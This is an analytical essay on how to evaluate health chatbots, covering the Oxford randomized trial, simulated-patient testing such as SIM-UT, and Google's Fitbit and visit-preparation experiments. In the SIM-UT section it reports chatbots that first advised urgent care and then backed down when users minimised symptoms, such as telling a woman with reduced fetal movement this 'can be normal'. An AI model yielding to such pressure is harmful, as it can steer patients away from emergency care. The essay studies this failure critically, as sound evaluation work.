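The first change removes facts that participants leave out. The second replaces the single message with a conversation. A loss here is surprising because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to get the information it needs. The transcripts suggest some explanations, such as narrow questions that left little room for a diagnosis and correct early answers that were followed by wrong ones. The last change keeps the conversation the same but bases the score on what the participant wrote down afterwards.

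Raman and colleagues sort what benchmarks miss into two groups, what happens during the conversation and what happens after it. The first two changes fall in the first group, which accounts for 31 points, and the last falls in the second, which accounts for 30. From this the researchers conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

The size of each loss depends on the order of the changes, as the researchers acknowledge. If they had first had the model talk with somebody who pasted in the doctors' full text, the loss might have been only two points, because no facts would have been missing. Switching to the participants' own words would then have accounted for the other 29 points, and wording would seem to explain nearly all of the conversation problem.

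They add that the 31-point total for the first two changes is the same in either order, but this is true only if the participant's decision comes last. In the table, about 53% of the relevant conditions that came up in conversation appeared in the final answer. If the same share had made it into the final answer when the model answered from the full text, about 50% of participants would have named a relevant condition. The participant's decision would then account for 45 points and the conversation for only 16. The even split depends on the order, and no single division is correct.

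The last column is more useful to a developer because it estimates what each repair could achieve. If the chatbot had every detail in the scenario but participants were no better at picking from its suggestions, the share naming a relevant condition would rise from 34% to about 50%. If participants always kept the right suggestion but the conversations did not improve, the share would rise to 64%. A chatbot could therefore help more by stating clearly which possibility matters most than by asking better questions, though this assumes that the two problems are independent.

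The figures are approximate. Raman and colleagues say a relevant condition came up in 64% of conversations, while Bean and colleagues report three percentages that average 69%. Using 69%, the split would be about 26 points for the conversation and 35 for the decision. Raman and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration based on one trial, and it covers only the naming of conditions. They suggest separate studies of how often people follow the disposition a chatbot recommends, because if nearly everybody did, testing the recommendation alone would be almost enough.

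### Have newer models fixed the problem?

The most common objection to the trial is that its models are old. According to The Star, OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

More follow-up questions should help with incomplete messages. But OpenAI didn't say how often its earlier models asked them, and if a model once asked in 5% of conversations, it would now ask in only 30%. Better questions also don't help a participant choose between three suggestions at the end. The 2024 models already scored 95% on identifying conditions when they had all the facts, so extra medical knowledge could add very little there. But the models alone chose the right disposition only 56% of the time, so a newer model that gave better advice could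 well lead to better decisions.

Bean and colleagues accept that newer or specialized models might do better on medical benchmarks than the ones they tested. They consider it unclear whether users would benefit, or whether the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a person would only widen. Only another trial can settle that, and the team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

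A larger trial with 2025 models has already taken place in China. According to the registration on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan enrolled 6,360 adults between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned them to a search engine or to DeepSeek (v3 or r1). Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, 12 for each of four levels of urgency. The registration, last updated in November 2025, contains no results, so it doesn't yet show whether newer models help.

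The design improves on the Oxford trial in some ways. It has nearly five times as many vignettes, so the result will depend less on a few illnesses. Participants also give a diagnosis and a level of care both before and after they use their assigned tool, so the researchers can count how many people the chatbot moved from a wrong decision to a right one, and how many it moved the other way. The share of people with the right answer at the end would not distinguish a chatbot that changed nobody's mind from one that corrected as many people as it misled.

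The registered rule for excluding people who finish implausibly fast could bias the comparison. The cut-off is 180 seconds in the search group and 360 seconds in the chatbot group, so a careless participant who takes four minutes would be excluded only if they were in the chatbot group. If careless people make worse decisions, DeepSeek will look better than it should. Reporting the results for everyone who took part, alongside the main analysis, would show how much this matters.

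### Invented illnesses and paid volunteers

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network for evaluating medical AI, told the New York Times that people may ask about a made-up scenario differently than about their own health. The Oxford researchers used written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. They recommend testing chatbots in more realistic conditions once they succeed with scenarios.

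The bias could go either way. A volunteer's scenario includes the deciding fact, even if she doesn't recognize its importance, while someone in pain may never have noticed how fast it started. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. If the chatbot asks whether pressing on the stomach makes the pain worse and the scenario doesn't mention it, the volunteer can only guess. A chatbot that asks excellent questions might therefore benefit less from them in this trial than in ordinary use.

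Participants received £2.25 each, so some probably hurried. The control group received the same amount, which partly protects the comparison, and the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of one group more than another. But low effort may have hurt the chatbot users' results more, because describing an illness over several messages takes work, whereas someone in the control group could type two symptoms into a search engine and read the first NHS page. The trial can't distinguish people who were unable to use the chatbot well from people who didn't bother.

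Real patients have more reason to make an effort, but they are older and sicker on average than the general population. The ten scenarios covered mostly familiar conditions, and Bean and colleagues warn that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms. A search engine works best when a person already has some idea what to look up, so a chatbot might have a greater advantage with a little-known illness.

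### What the scores count

The 34% figure depends on what people wrote to explain their choice. A participant who chose the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as the only reason scored zero on conditions, despite making the right decision. The models were asked directly for conditions, so some of the 61-point gap may reflect how people answer survey questions. This doesn't easily explain why the control group did better, since it answered the same question. However, people who had just read a web page about gallstones may have had the name fresh in their minds.

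The matching seems reliable. The software accepted misspellings and small variations. In a sample of 200 answers that the researchers scored by hand, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

Dispositions are the better measure for judging safety, but scoring them as right or wrong treats small and large errors alike. If the doctors chose an ambulance, going to the emergency department by car counts as wrong, and so does staying in bed. Bean and colleagues report over- and underestimates separately for this reason. The reference dispositions came from the three doctors who had written the scenarios, while the reference conditions came from four others. Outside doctors might have disagreed with some of the dispositions, which would lower the scores of the models and all four groups.

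### Choosing whom to compare with

Members of the control group could search the web and read the NHS website, so the trial doesn't show how chatbot users would compare with people who had no help at all. Search is still a fair comparison, because hardly anyone with an internet connection has no help, and a company that releases a health chatbot is offering a replacement for the search engine. If the chatbot only matches the search engine, releasing it doesn't improve people's decisions, even if it is much better than no help.

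In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares testing of this kind with clinical trials of new medicines. The main similarity is the control group, which showed that people decide about as badly without a chatbot as with one. If Bean and colleagues had tested only the people with chatbots, they would have found that fewer than 45% chose the right disposition, against 56% for the models alone, and might have concluded that using a chatbot makes people's decisions worse. The 34% for conditions also has no obvious meaning by itself, but comparison with the control group makes it evidence that the chatbots left people less well informed than their usual sources would have.

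Even a good benchmark can't provide this information, because it measures the chatbot's answers, not what the same people would have done without the chatbot. What they would have used instead also varies from place to place. The NHS website is free, written for the public and familiar to most people in Britain. The same chatbot might do better than the alternatives where people have no equivalent website or can't read the language of the best ones. A result from Britain is therefore weak evidence about a release in a country with poorer sources.

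Developers sometimes compare a chatbot with another chatbot instead of with no chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, October 2026) compared a Google chatbot with a more basic one built on the same model. This comparison can show whether the added design work helped, but not whether people would do better without a chatbot.

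The way people usually look up health information is also changing. In autumn 2024, few search results included AI-written summaries, so the Oxford control group mostly read pages written by people. Anyone repeating the trial now would have to decide whether to let control participants use a chatbot if they normally would. Forbidding chatbots, as the Wuhan researchers did, keeps the groups distinct and measures the effect of using a chatbot at all. If control participants can use them, the trial measures what a new chatbot adds to the ones people already have, which is closer to the decision a company faces before a release.

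## Whether simulated patients can replace people in testing

The Oxford researchers needed nearly eight weeks to collect their data, and few developers would wait that long before every update. Simulated patients, played by a language model, are an appealing substitute because developers can quickly rerun a test with thousands of them whenever the chatbot changes.

In medical schools, "simulated patient" usually means a human actor. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes actors as highly realistic but costly to recruit and train. Google used actors in early studies of its medical chatbot AMIE.

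### How a simulated patient is built

The model playing the patient needs the facts of the case. For the woman with the sudden headache, these would include her age, her stiff neck, the two ibuprofen and how fast the pain came on. The model also needs a persona, which sets how she talks and what worries her. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a project that trains medical AI on simulated patients, a patient who knows little about medicine might say "the little white heart pill" instead of "atenolol".

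Disclosure rules determine what the simulated patient reveals and when. The simulator in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) keeps undisclosed facts in a private record and removes each one after the simulated user reports disclosing it. ResidencyRL hides the grading criteria and the medical AI's internal reasoning from the patient model so the patient can't accidentally confirm a suspected diagnosis.

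A stopping rule ends the conversation, for example after ten exchanges or when the patient has decided what to do. The limit matters because a test that stops after eight exchanges won't detect that a chatbot abandons good advice in the ninth.

### The Oxford simulation

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated patients. GPT-4o played every patient, whichever chatbot was being tested. They instructed it to act as someone with no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use everyday language and keep messages short, but they did not tell it to hold facts back. Each conversation ended when the simulated patient had answered the same two questions as the human participants. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

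| | Models alone | Simulated patients | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |

A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated people's accuracy by at least 13 percentage points on dispositions and 26 on conditions. On dispositions, the simulated patients did about as well as the models alone. They may have passed on the chatbot's recommendation, or GPT-4o may have used medical knowledge it was supposed to lack.

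The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right disposition or none did. The published margin of error for dispositions is 5.6 points either way, calculated as if all 300 conversations were independent. If each combination counts once, the margin is about 18 points.

A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each chatbot, relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy across the ten scenarios. The slope of that line, called the regression coefficient, is how many points human accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy. If the slope is zero, the line does not help predict human accuracy.

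| Chatbot | Slope for dispositions (95% interval) | Slope for conditions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.33) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.12) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (−0.18 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.52 to 0.50) |

Nearly all the simulated disposition scores were either 0% or 100%, so the slopes in the first column roughly measure how much more accurate people were on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. For people using GPT-4o, the difference was about 33 points. The simulated scores therefore give some information about human accuracy, though the true difference could be as small as 8 points. A slope near 1 was always unlikely, because people would have had to be nearly unanimous too.

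The results for conditions are worse, with no sign of a positive relationship for any chatbot. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but developers have no reason to rely on one.

The experiment tested only one patient model with one short prompt. A better simulated patient might predict more, but it would have to avoid several flaws that researchers have since measured.

### Too helpful and too similar

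*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Health chatbot tests using such simulated users would miss the incomplete first messages that caused so much trouble in the Oxford study. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users.

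Simulated patients also vary less than real ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, and compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total scores. The real respondents' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models'. On a depression questionnaire, real respondents with high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while no model did so for more than 4.5%. A simulated patient that reports nearly every symptom can't test whether a chatbot notices which ones are absent. In interviews, giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the variation.

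Pushback is harder to imitate. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with the user. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. The main simulator, based on GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right. After a disagreement, it pushed back 49% of the time when another model judged the assistant wrong and 21% when that model judged the assistant right.

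A simulated patient with this habit would rarely argue against correct advice to go to hospital, though that is the situation testers most need to see. Showing the simulator examples of real replies did not fix the problem. After a disagreement, two Claude simulators changed their behaviour about as much as real users did, but they pushed back far too often overall.

### SIM-UT and three WhatsApp chatbots

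Developers can get around this by telling the simulated patient to argue. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) did so in *SIM-UT* with three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes and lifestyle coach for women in Kenya, and a service in India that screens people for a breathing rehabilitation programme. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the framework, and most of the others work for organizations that run or host the chatbots.

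Each simulated user combined a persona with a scenario. One persona was a Kenyan woman who had been told to eat brown rice and oats but could afford only maize and wheat flour. She asked what she should do in a mixture of Swahili and English. Local experts compared the personas with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they considered the personas representative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the users' messages, mentioning symptoms gradually over up to ten turns. A conversation could end earlier if the chatbot handed it to a clinician or the user was satisfied.

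The researchers ran each chatbot on two underlying models, Google's medically trained MedGemma and either ChatGPT or Claude. Over more than 5,000 turns, the most important fault was that chatbots recognized an emergency but backed down when the user minimized it. When a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, the chatbot correctly told her to get urgent care. She then said she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, and it replied that this "can be normal". Another chatbot backed down about vaginal bleeding at 18 weeks, and the conversation ended at the ninth turn. In Kenya, the advice initially held in only two of the nine scenarios where users minimized their symptoms.

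Scripted tests such as MedPRESS had already found that models give in to pressure. SIM-UT had simulated patients write to the chatbots' WhatsApp numbers, so it also found faults in the surrounding software that a test of the model alone would have missed. In one case, the Kenyan chatbot warned a woman about high blood pressure after childbirth, and the session ended when she sent a polite reply. In another, it flagged a concern for clinicians and returned the user to the main menu, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the chatbot nor a human.

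A fault in the test also let the chatbot's memory carry over between simulated patients in the first three Kenyan rounds, and it addressed a farmer as a new mother. Mittal and colleagues warn that scores from those rounds are unreliable.

### How clinicians checked the findings

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the conversations, using criteria set by local experts. An audiologist reviewed the findings in South Africa and another clinician reviewed those in Kenya. Their comments led to changes in both the chatbots and the criteria. In India, two physiotherapists decided the right answer for all 43 cases before the simulations began, which is a stronger check because the chatbot's replies can't influence their decisions.

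In South Africa and Kenya, a single clinician set the reference answers. Reviewers sometimes disagreed. When the Kenyan chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of emergency care, the evaluation team called the decision one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

After changes to the prompts and the software, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice in every scenario where users minimized their symptoms. This is good evidence that the team fixed the faults it had found, but weaker evidence of how the chatbot would respond to new patients, because the team used these same conversations to design the fixes. One repaired case still looks unsafe. A South African parent described signs of meningitis in a child. The revised chatbot refused seven times to say that they could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to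 a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

### Finding faults or estimating performance

A tester can find a fault in a single conversation. The reply about the baby's movements is dangerous even if only one woman in ten thousand would argue that way. The simulated patient doesn't have to be typical, but its messages have to be plausible, and a clinician has to confirm that the reply was wrong.

Simulated patients can be used to estimate how well a chatbot will work for the public only if they leave out facts, argue and misunderstand as often as real people do, and then make the same decisions. In SIM-UT, the testers chose how many users would minimize their symptoms, so two out of nine is not an estimate of the rate in real use. Estimating benefit also requires a control group without the chatbot, but a simulated patient in that group would still have its own model's medical knowledge, so it would poorly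 represent someone using a search engine.

The evidence supports using simulated patients to find faults and to check after each update that old faults have not returned, but not to estimate how well people will do with a chatbot. The Oxford results suggest that such estimates can be badly wrong. A test that finds no faults also doesn't show that a chatbot is safe, since the simulated patients may never raise a problem that would expose a fault.

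### Learning from real conversations

Training a simulator on real users' messages may make its estimates more accurate. The best evidence comes from outside health. *ChatBench* (2025) trained a simulator on people's conversations with AI about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. Before training, the simulator greatly overestimated how often people and AI together would get the right answer, because it could not reproduce human mistakes. After training, its estimates were closer to the real results.

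*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found that better prompts were not enough to make a simulated user of a conversational search system match real users. By default, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Where real users' searches found little, a prompted simulator overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, and telling it to be brief only reduced the error to 0.087. Training the model on real messages reduced the error to 0.014, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evaluation used only 82 turns, which were kept out of the training.

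*The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and presents a simulator with separate settings for clinical facts, emotion, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. In tests of four models with five personas, communication style significantly changed the models' judgements of urgency, which is a good reason to test with more than one kind of patient.

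A simulated patient can hold a realistic conversation and still make a decision that a real patient would not. A stronger test is whether it can predict the results of a trial with human users. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could train a simulated patient on some of the ten scenarios and see whether it predicts what people decided in the others. The 48 vignettes in the Wuhan trial would allow a much better test, if its conversations become available. A simulator that passed would still need retesting when chatbots changed substantially, because people might respond differently to the new ones.

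## Randomized experiments inside a consumer health app

A company with a health app can test chatbots on people asking about their own health, rather than on simulated patients or on volunteers acting out someone else's symptoms, as the Oxford participants did. The app can randomly assign users to different versions. Google published two such experiments in 2026, one with people who wanted an explanation for their symptoms and one with people preparing for a doctor's appointment.

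### Five versions of a symptom interview

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested a research chatbot in the app for Google's Fitbit fitness trackers from June 2025 to April 2026. The chatbot's five versions all ran on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash and differed only in their standing instructions. In total, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation.

| Version | Instructions about questions | When it lists possible diagnoses |
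|---|---|---|
| Base | None, beyond keeping to health topics | Whenever it chooses |
| Fixed canonical | Ask a set list of questions that doctors learn in training | At the end |
| Flexible canonical | Cover the same subjects in its own words and skip what is irrelevant | At the end |
| Dynamic, live updates | Choose its own questions | After every message and at the end |
| Dynamic, final output only | Choose its own questions | At the end |

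The Base version imitated an ordinary chatbot. It could ask questions but didn't have to. The other four versions had to interview the user, asking at most two questions at a time.

Two published conversations show why the interview matters. In one, the user typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot asked several questions in a single reply, and the user answered "Headache". The user's doctor had diagnosed Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, but the chatbot only mentioned thyroid disorders among many possible causes of tiredness. In the other, the user reported an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain and cloudy urine. The chatbot asked a few questions at a time over four exchanges, then listed five possibilities, starting with the user's diagnosis, a urinary tract infection.

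### What people turned out to have

To score the chatbot, the researchers needed to know what was wrong with each person. At the end of the conversation, the app asked participants for any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider. Those who had not seen a provider got a reminder two weeks later.

| Stage | People | Share of those who completed a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 40,000 | – |
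| Completed a conversation | 13,917 | 100% |
| Had a usable conversation and diagnosis | 1,228 | 8.8% |
| Had their conversation reviewed by clinicians | 517 | 3.7% |

The chatbot's first five suggestions included the reported diagnosis for 72.6% of the 1,228 people, and its first suggestion matched for 43.2%. Another Gemini model graded the matches. When Breda and colleagues compared its grades with clinicians', most disagreements were cases where the model had accepted a match that the clinician had not. On 50 tidy symptom-checker vignettes, Gemini's list contained the right diagnosis 91.5% of the time. The vignettes covered different illnesses, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to diagnose real users.

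The reported diagnoses are imperfect too, because people misremember what a doctor told them and doctors make mistakes. Some participants also had their diagnosis before they opened the chatbot. A man who has had migraines for years may describe them in his neurologist's words, which makes them much easier for the chatbot to identify than if he had no idea what was wrong.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what was wrong with the other 12,689 people. From the data alone, the chatbot's true accuracy could be anywhere from 6%, if it was wrong about all of them, to 98%, if it was right about everyone, though neither extreme is plausible. Many of these people probably recovered without seeing a doctor. They include the people who decided against an appointment, for whom the chatbot's advice mattered most.

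Breda and colleagues compared people who reported a diagnosis with the whole group and found only small differences in age, sex, weight and type of illness. This is somewhat reassuring, but the type of illness was the chatbot's guess, and the comparison doesn't cover how ill people were or whether they took the chatbot's advice.

The researchers also excluded conversations that Gemini classified as containing too little information to support any diagnosis. Gathering enough information from users was part of the chatbot's task, so this exclusion removed some of its worst failures from the score.

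### Whether the questions helped

The four interviewing versions did clearly better than the Base version. The two with doctors' standard questions were right 75.6% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 71.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, interviewing gave "27.34% higher accuracy" on average. The Base version was therefore right about 58% of the time if that is a relative increase, or about 46% if it means percentage points.

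Follow-up questions are the most likely reason the interviewing versions did better, but the versions differed in other ways. Only the interviewing versions were told to list five possible diagnoses, and a reply that names two conditions has fewer chances to match than a list of five. In a fairer supplementary comparison, the researchers generated a list from the transcript when a Base conversation had none. The interviewing versions were also told to act as an expert diagnostician or a highly skilled medical assistant. The experiment therefore shows that the whole set of instructions worked, and a developer who copied only the questions might gain less.

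Long interviews may also drive people away. About 26,000 people enrolled but never completed a conversation, and the published total combines all five versions, so it doesn't show whether the interviewing versions lost more people. If they did, their advantage among people who finished would overstate their value to everyone who opened the app. Counting abandoned conversations as failures would make the comparison fairer.

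Testing newer models on the old transcripts can't settle these questions. Breda and colleagues tried this with later Gemini models, and the diagnoses improved slightly. But the transcripts contain only answers to the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash asked, so the test could not show whether a newer model would have run a better interview.

### The comparison with doctors

Three family doctors reviewed the 517 conversations. For each conversation, two doctors read the transcript with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and each listed five diagnoses. The third ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written them. *SymptomAI*, Google's post about the study, reports that the chatbot's list ranked first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance (Breda and Sunshine, 2026).

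The third doctor then saw the reported diagnosis and marked which lists contained it. The chatbot was right more often than the doctors, with an odds ratio of 2.47. Because the comparison was paired, this ratio excludes cases where both were right or both were wrong. For every case that only the doctor got right, there were about two and a half that only the chatbot got right.

This is good evidence that the chatbot reads a transcript well, but poor evidence that it diagnoses patients better than doctors do, because these doctors could not ask their own questions, examine anyone or order tests. Breda and colleagues think these limits made little difference, since the chatbot also did better on conversations the doctors considered informative enough. But a doctor who reads someone else's interview can't know what the patient would have said to a different question.

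The results also cover only the chatbot's list of five possibilities. For the woman with the sudden headache, a list with migraine first and bleeding around the brain fifth would count as correct. The study did not measure whether people chose the right possibility from the list. Participants in the Oxford study were only slightly better than chance at that. The study also had no reference answer for how soon each person needed care.

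The doctors rated how likely each conversation was to cause harm and how serious that harm could be. The paper shows the share of harmful responses only in a small chart, with no number in the text, although harm is what a developer most needs to know about before release. The ratings are also judgments of what a reply could have led to rather than records of what happened to the participants.

### Preparing for a doctor's visit

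The second experiment had the more modest aim of helping people prepare for an appointment. Tan and colleagues offered a chatbot to people in the Google Health app who said they wanted to do this. The control version had light instructions to stay on health topics, give no medical advice and maintain a summary for the visit. Two structured versions, one more concise, also led the user through what the visit might involve, what the doctor might ask and which questions to raise. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main analysis combined the structured versions, which had produced similar results.

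Clinicians rated 272 completed conversations, and participants filled in a survey after 460. The table gives the share of ratings that were 4 or 5 out of 5. For the clinicians' ratings, a conversation counted toward that share only if every part of it scored 4 or 5.

| Outcome | Control | Structured versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: fitted to the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
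| Clinicians: appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Clinicians: medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Participants: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Participants: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Participants: confident of making the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Participants: satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Participants: likely to use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in appropriateness and safety. Tan and colleagues conclude that the structured versions were more useful without being less safe, but the study was too small to establish the safety claim. The safety percentages correspond to 12 of 189 structured conversations and 3 of 83 control conversations with at least one part rated 3 or lower. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse to 3 points better for the structured versions.

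Most of the lower safety ratings were for the part of the conversation where the chatbot collects information. For that part, clinicians judged whether the chatbot told people with warning signs to seek care immediately, which is the closest either experiment comes to testing triage. About 6% of the structured conversations did not meet this standard.

Combining the two structured versions can also hide a problem. Five structured conversations were highly useful but fell short on safety or appropriateness, and all five came from the concise version. This may be a coincidence with numbers this small, but a developer choosing between the two versions should look into it.

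### Who was left in the comparison

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, and they stay comparable only if people leave them at similar rates and for similar reasons. Of the 5,960 people randomized in the app, 1,656 started a conversation. The researchers then excluded conversations that were empty, not about health, started outside the intended route, or from people later found to be ineligible. That left 802 people and 866 conversations.

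After exclusions, the analysis included 50% of the people who had started with a structured version (667 of 1,335) but only 42% of those who had started with the control (135 of 321). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The standard version opens by asking what kind of doctor the user is going to see. That question may have drawn casual users into a real conversation, while similar people in the control group typed nothing useful and were excluded.

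The remaining groups also differed in the type of visit they were planning. In the structured group, 35.2% of conversations were about a visit to a specialist, compared with 22.7% in the control group. When Tan and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the structured versions still did significantly better on feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction, but no longer on the other two survey questions. Analyzing everyone who started a conversation, whatever they typed, would have preserved the original groups.

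The study has almost no data on whether the preparation helped at the visit itself. Two weeks later, the researchers received follow-up surveys for 95 conversations, and in 59 of them the person had seen a clinician. Of the 46 in the structured group, 71.7% had used the suggested topics, compared with 69.2% of the 13 in the control group. The control group is so small that one different answer would change its percentage by nearly eight points.

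### When users and clinicians disagree

Tan and colleagues also checked whether participants liked the conversations that clinicians rated highly. They found no significant correlation between any survey question and any clinical rating. Nearly all the estimated correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

From this they conclude that helpfulness to users and clinical quality are independent, but the data don't establish that. They tested whether each correlation was stronger than 0.3, so a weaker relationship would have counted as no finding. The clinicians also gave high marks to nearly everything (every summary got the top mark for safety), which leaves little variation to correlate with helpfulness. Only one clinician rated each conversation, and the resulting noise makes a real relationship harder to detect.

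Despite these objections, a developer can't use satisfaction as a measure of quality, because even a correlation of 0.3 would be far too weak. Suppose the woman with the headache asks for help preparing for an appointment next Thursday. The chatbot gives her a clear list of questions, and she rates it 5 because she feels well prepared and doesn't know she is in danger. A clinician who reads the same conversation sees that she should already be in hospital, but can't tell whether she found the list confusing or felt able to use it. A developer therefore needs both kinds of rating and should report them separately.

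### Better than another version, or better than nothing

Both experiments show which version does better with people who describe real concerns in their own words, which model-only benchmarks and simulated patients can't show. A developer who has decided to release a chatbot can use such a result directly. Both experiments indicate that a chatbot should lead the conversation and not just wait for questions.

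However, everyone in both experiments used a chatbot. Unlike the Oxford study, which had a control group, neither can show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one, so even the best of the five versions could be worse than a web search.

A chatbot can outperform another version and still be unsafe. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a study in which a Google health agent beat the company's general model on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

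A comparison group without a chatbot would not have been hard to add, because Google's apps already assign people at random and send them a survey two weeks later. In the Fitbit study, a sixth group could have received a page of ordinary health information, then access to the chatbot after the survey. For the visit study, the natural comparison is a printed list of questions to take to the doctor. Tan and colleagues describe their chatbot as a modern form of such lists, which led patients to ask more questions in earlier research.

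The outcomes would have to change too. Someone without a chatbot has no list of diagnoses to grade, but still decides whether to see a doctor and how soon, and those decisions can be measured. Xi (2026), writing for the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues of how people's intentions and actual care changed after they used an AI symptom checker. The study found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care.

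Google has also announced a randomized trial comparing AI with standard clinical practice among patients of Included Health, an American healthcare provider (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). The trial should show how AI performs within a medical service, which is a different question from whether a person at home should consult a chatbot.

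Landi (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that Apple began recruiting 200,000 people in the US in November 2026 for a study of how they use conversational health AI. A study that size can detect rare problems, but it still needs a comparison group without a chatbot to measure the chatbot's benefit.

### Fitbit owners and Google's own tests

People who own a fitness tracker and volunteer for research differ from typical patients. In the Fitbit study, 68% were women and only 14% were 60 or older, and the app had no record of their education or ethnicity. The visit study required English and an Android phone, and Tan and colleagues suspect that its participants were more comfortable with technology and better informed about health than most patients.

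This matters less for comparing versions than for judging how well any of them works, since every version had the same kind of user. But the best version for these users may not be best for everyone. Someone who finds it hard to describe symptoms might gain more from an interview than a confident Fitbit owner would, or might quit before finishing it.

To check whether their results held more widely, Breda and colleagues surveyed 1,509 people from a general consumer panel and turned the answers into transcripts. The chatbot's list was right for 77.7% of them, slightly better than for the Fitbit users, but the paper's main text gives figures that reverse the order, 75.2% for the panel and 80.0% for Fitbit users. The panel members filled in a structured questionnaire about an illness that a doctor had already diagnosed. The results therefore show that the model can diagnose a broader group from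 complete information, but not that it can get that information in conversation.

Google employees designed and analysed both experiments, and Google's models screened conversations and graded many of the diagnoses. Google also has a commercial interest in the results. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* lists the sources used to develop the company's coach, including feedback from the Symptom Checker study in Fitbit Labs, the part of the app where SymptomAI ran. Outsiders could hardly have run these experiments, since only an app's owner can change what its users see.

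Some of the safeguards were good. The clinicians didn't know which version or author they were rating, and both papers include the chatbots' full instructions. Google is also releasing the Fitbit conversations, with identifying details removed, to qualified researchers, who can check how much the exclusions and the automated grading affected the results. It would be a stronger safeguard if an independent group held the assignment list and ran an analysis fixed in advance.

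### Testing on people before safety is known

An ethics board approved both studies, and all participants gave consent. The best argument for running them is that people already ask chatbots about their symptoms, without a consent form and without anyone learning from the outcome. The Base version in the Fitbit study was close to what participants could have got from Gemini anyway.

The consent form for the Fitbit study described it as a "non-interventional, observational survey" and not as medical care. That is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that told people what might be wrong with them. Four versions of the chatbot also had instructions to recommend immediate care when the symptoms called for it, but the Base version did not, so participants were randomly assigned to have or lack that protection. Clinicians read the conversations only afterwards, whereas in a supervised trial a doctor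 can step in while the patient is still there.

The visit study was more cautious. It excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy, and it showed users on-screen instructions to call the emergency services in an emergency. Exclusions like these protect participants, but they leave the chatbot untested on people who will use it after release. They also don't catch everyone, and the researchers later had to remove 53 conversations from people who should have been excluded.

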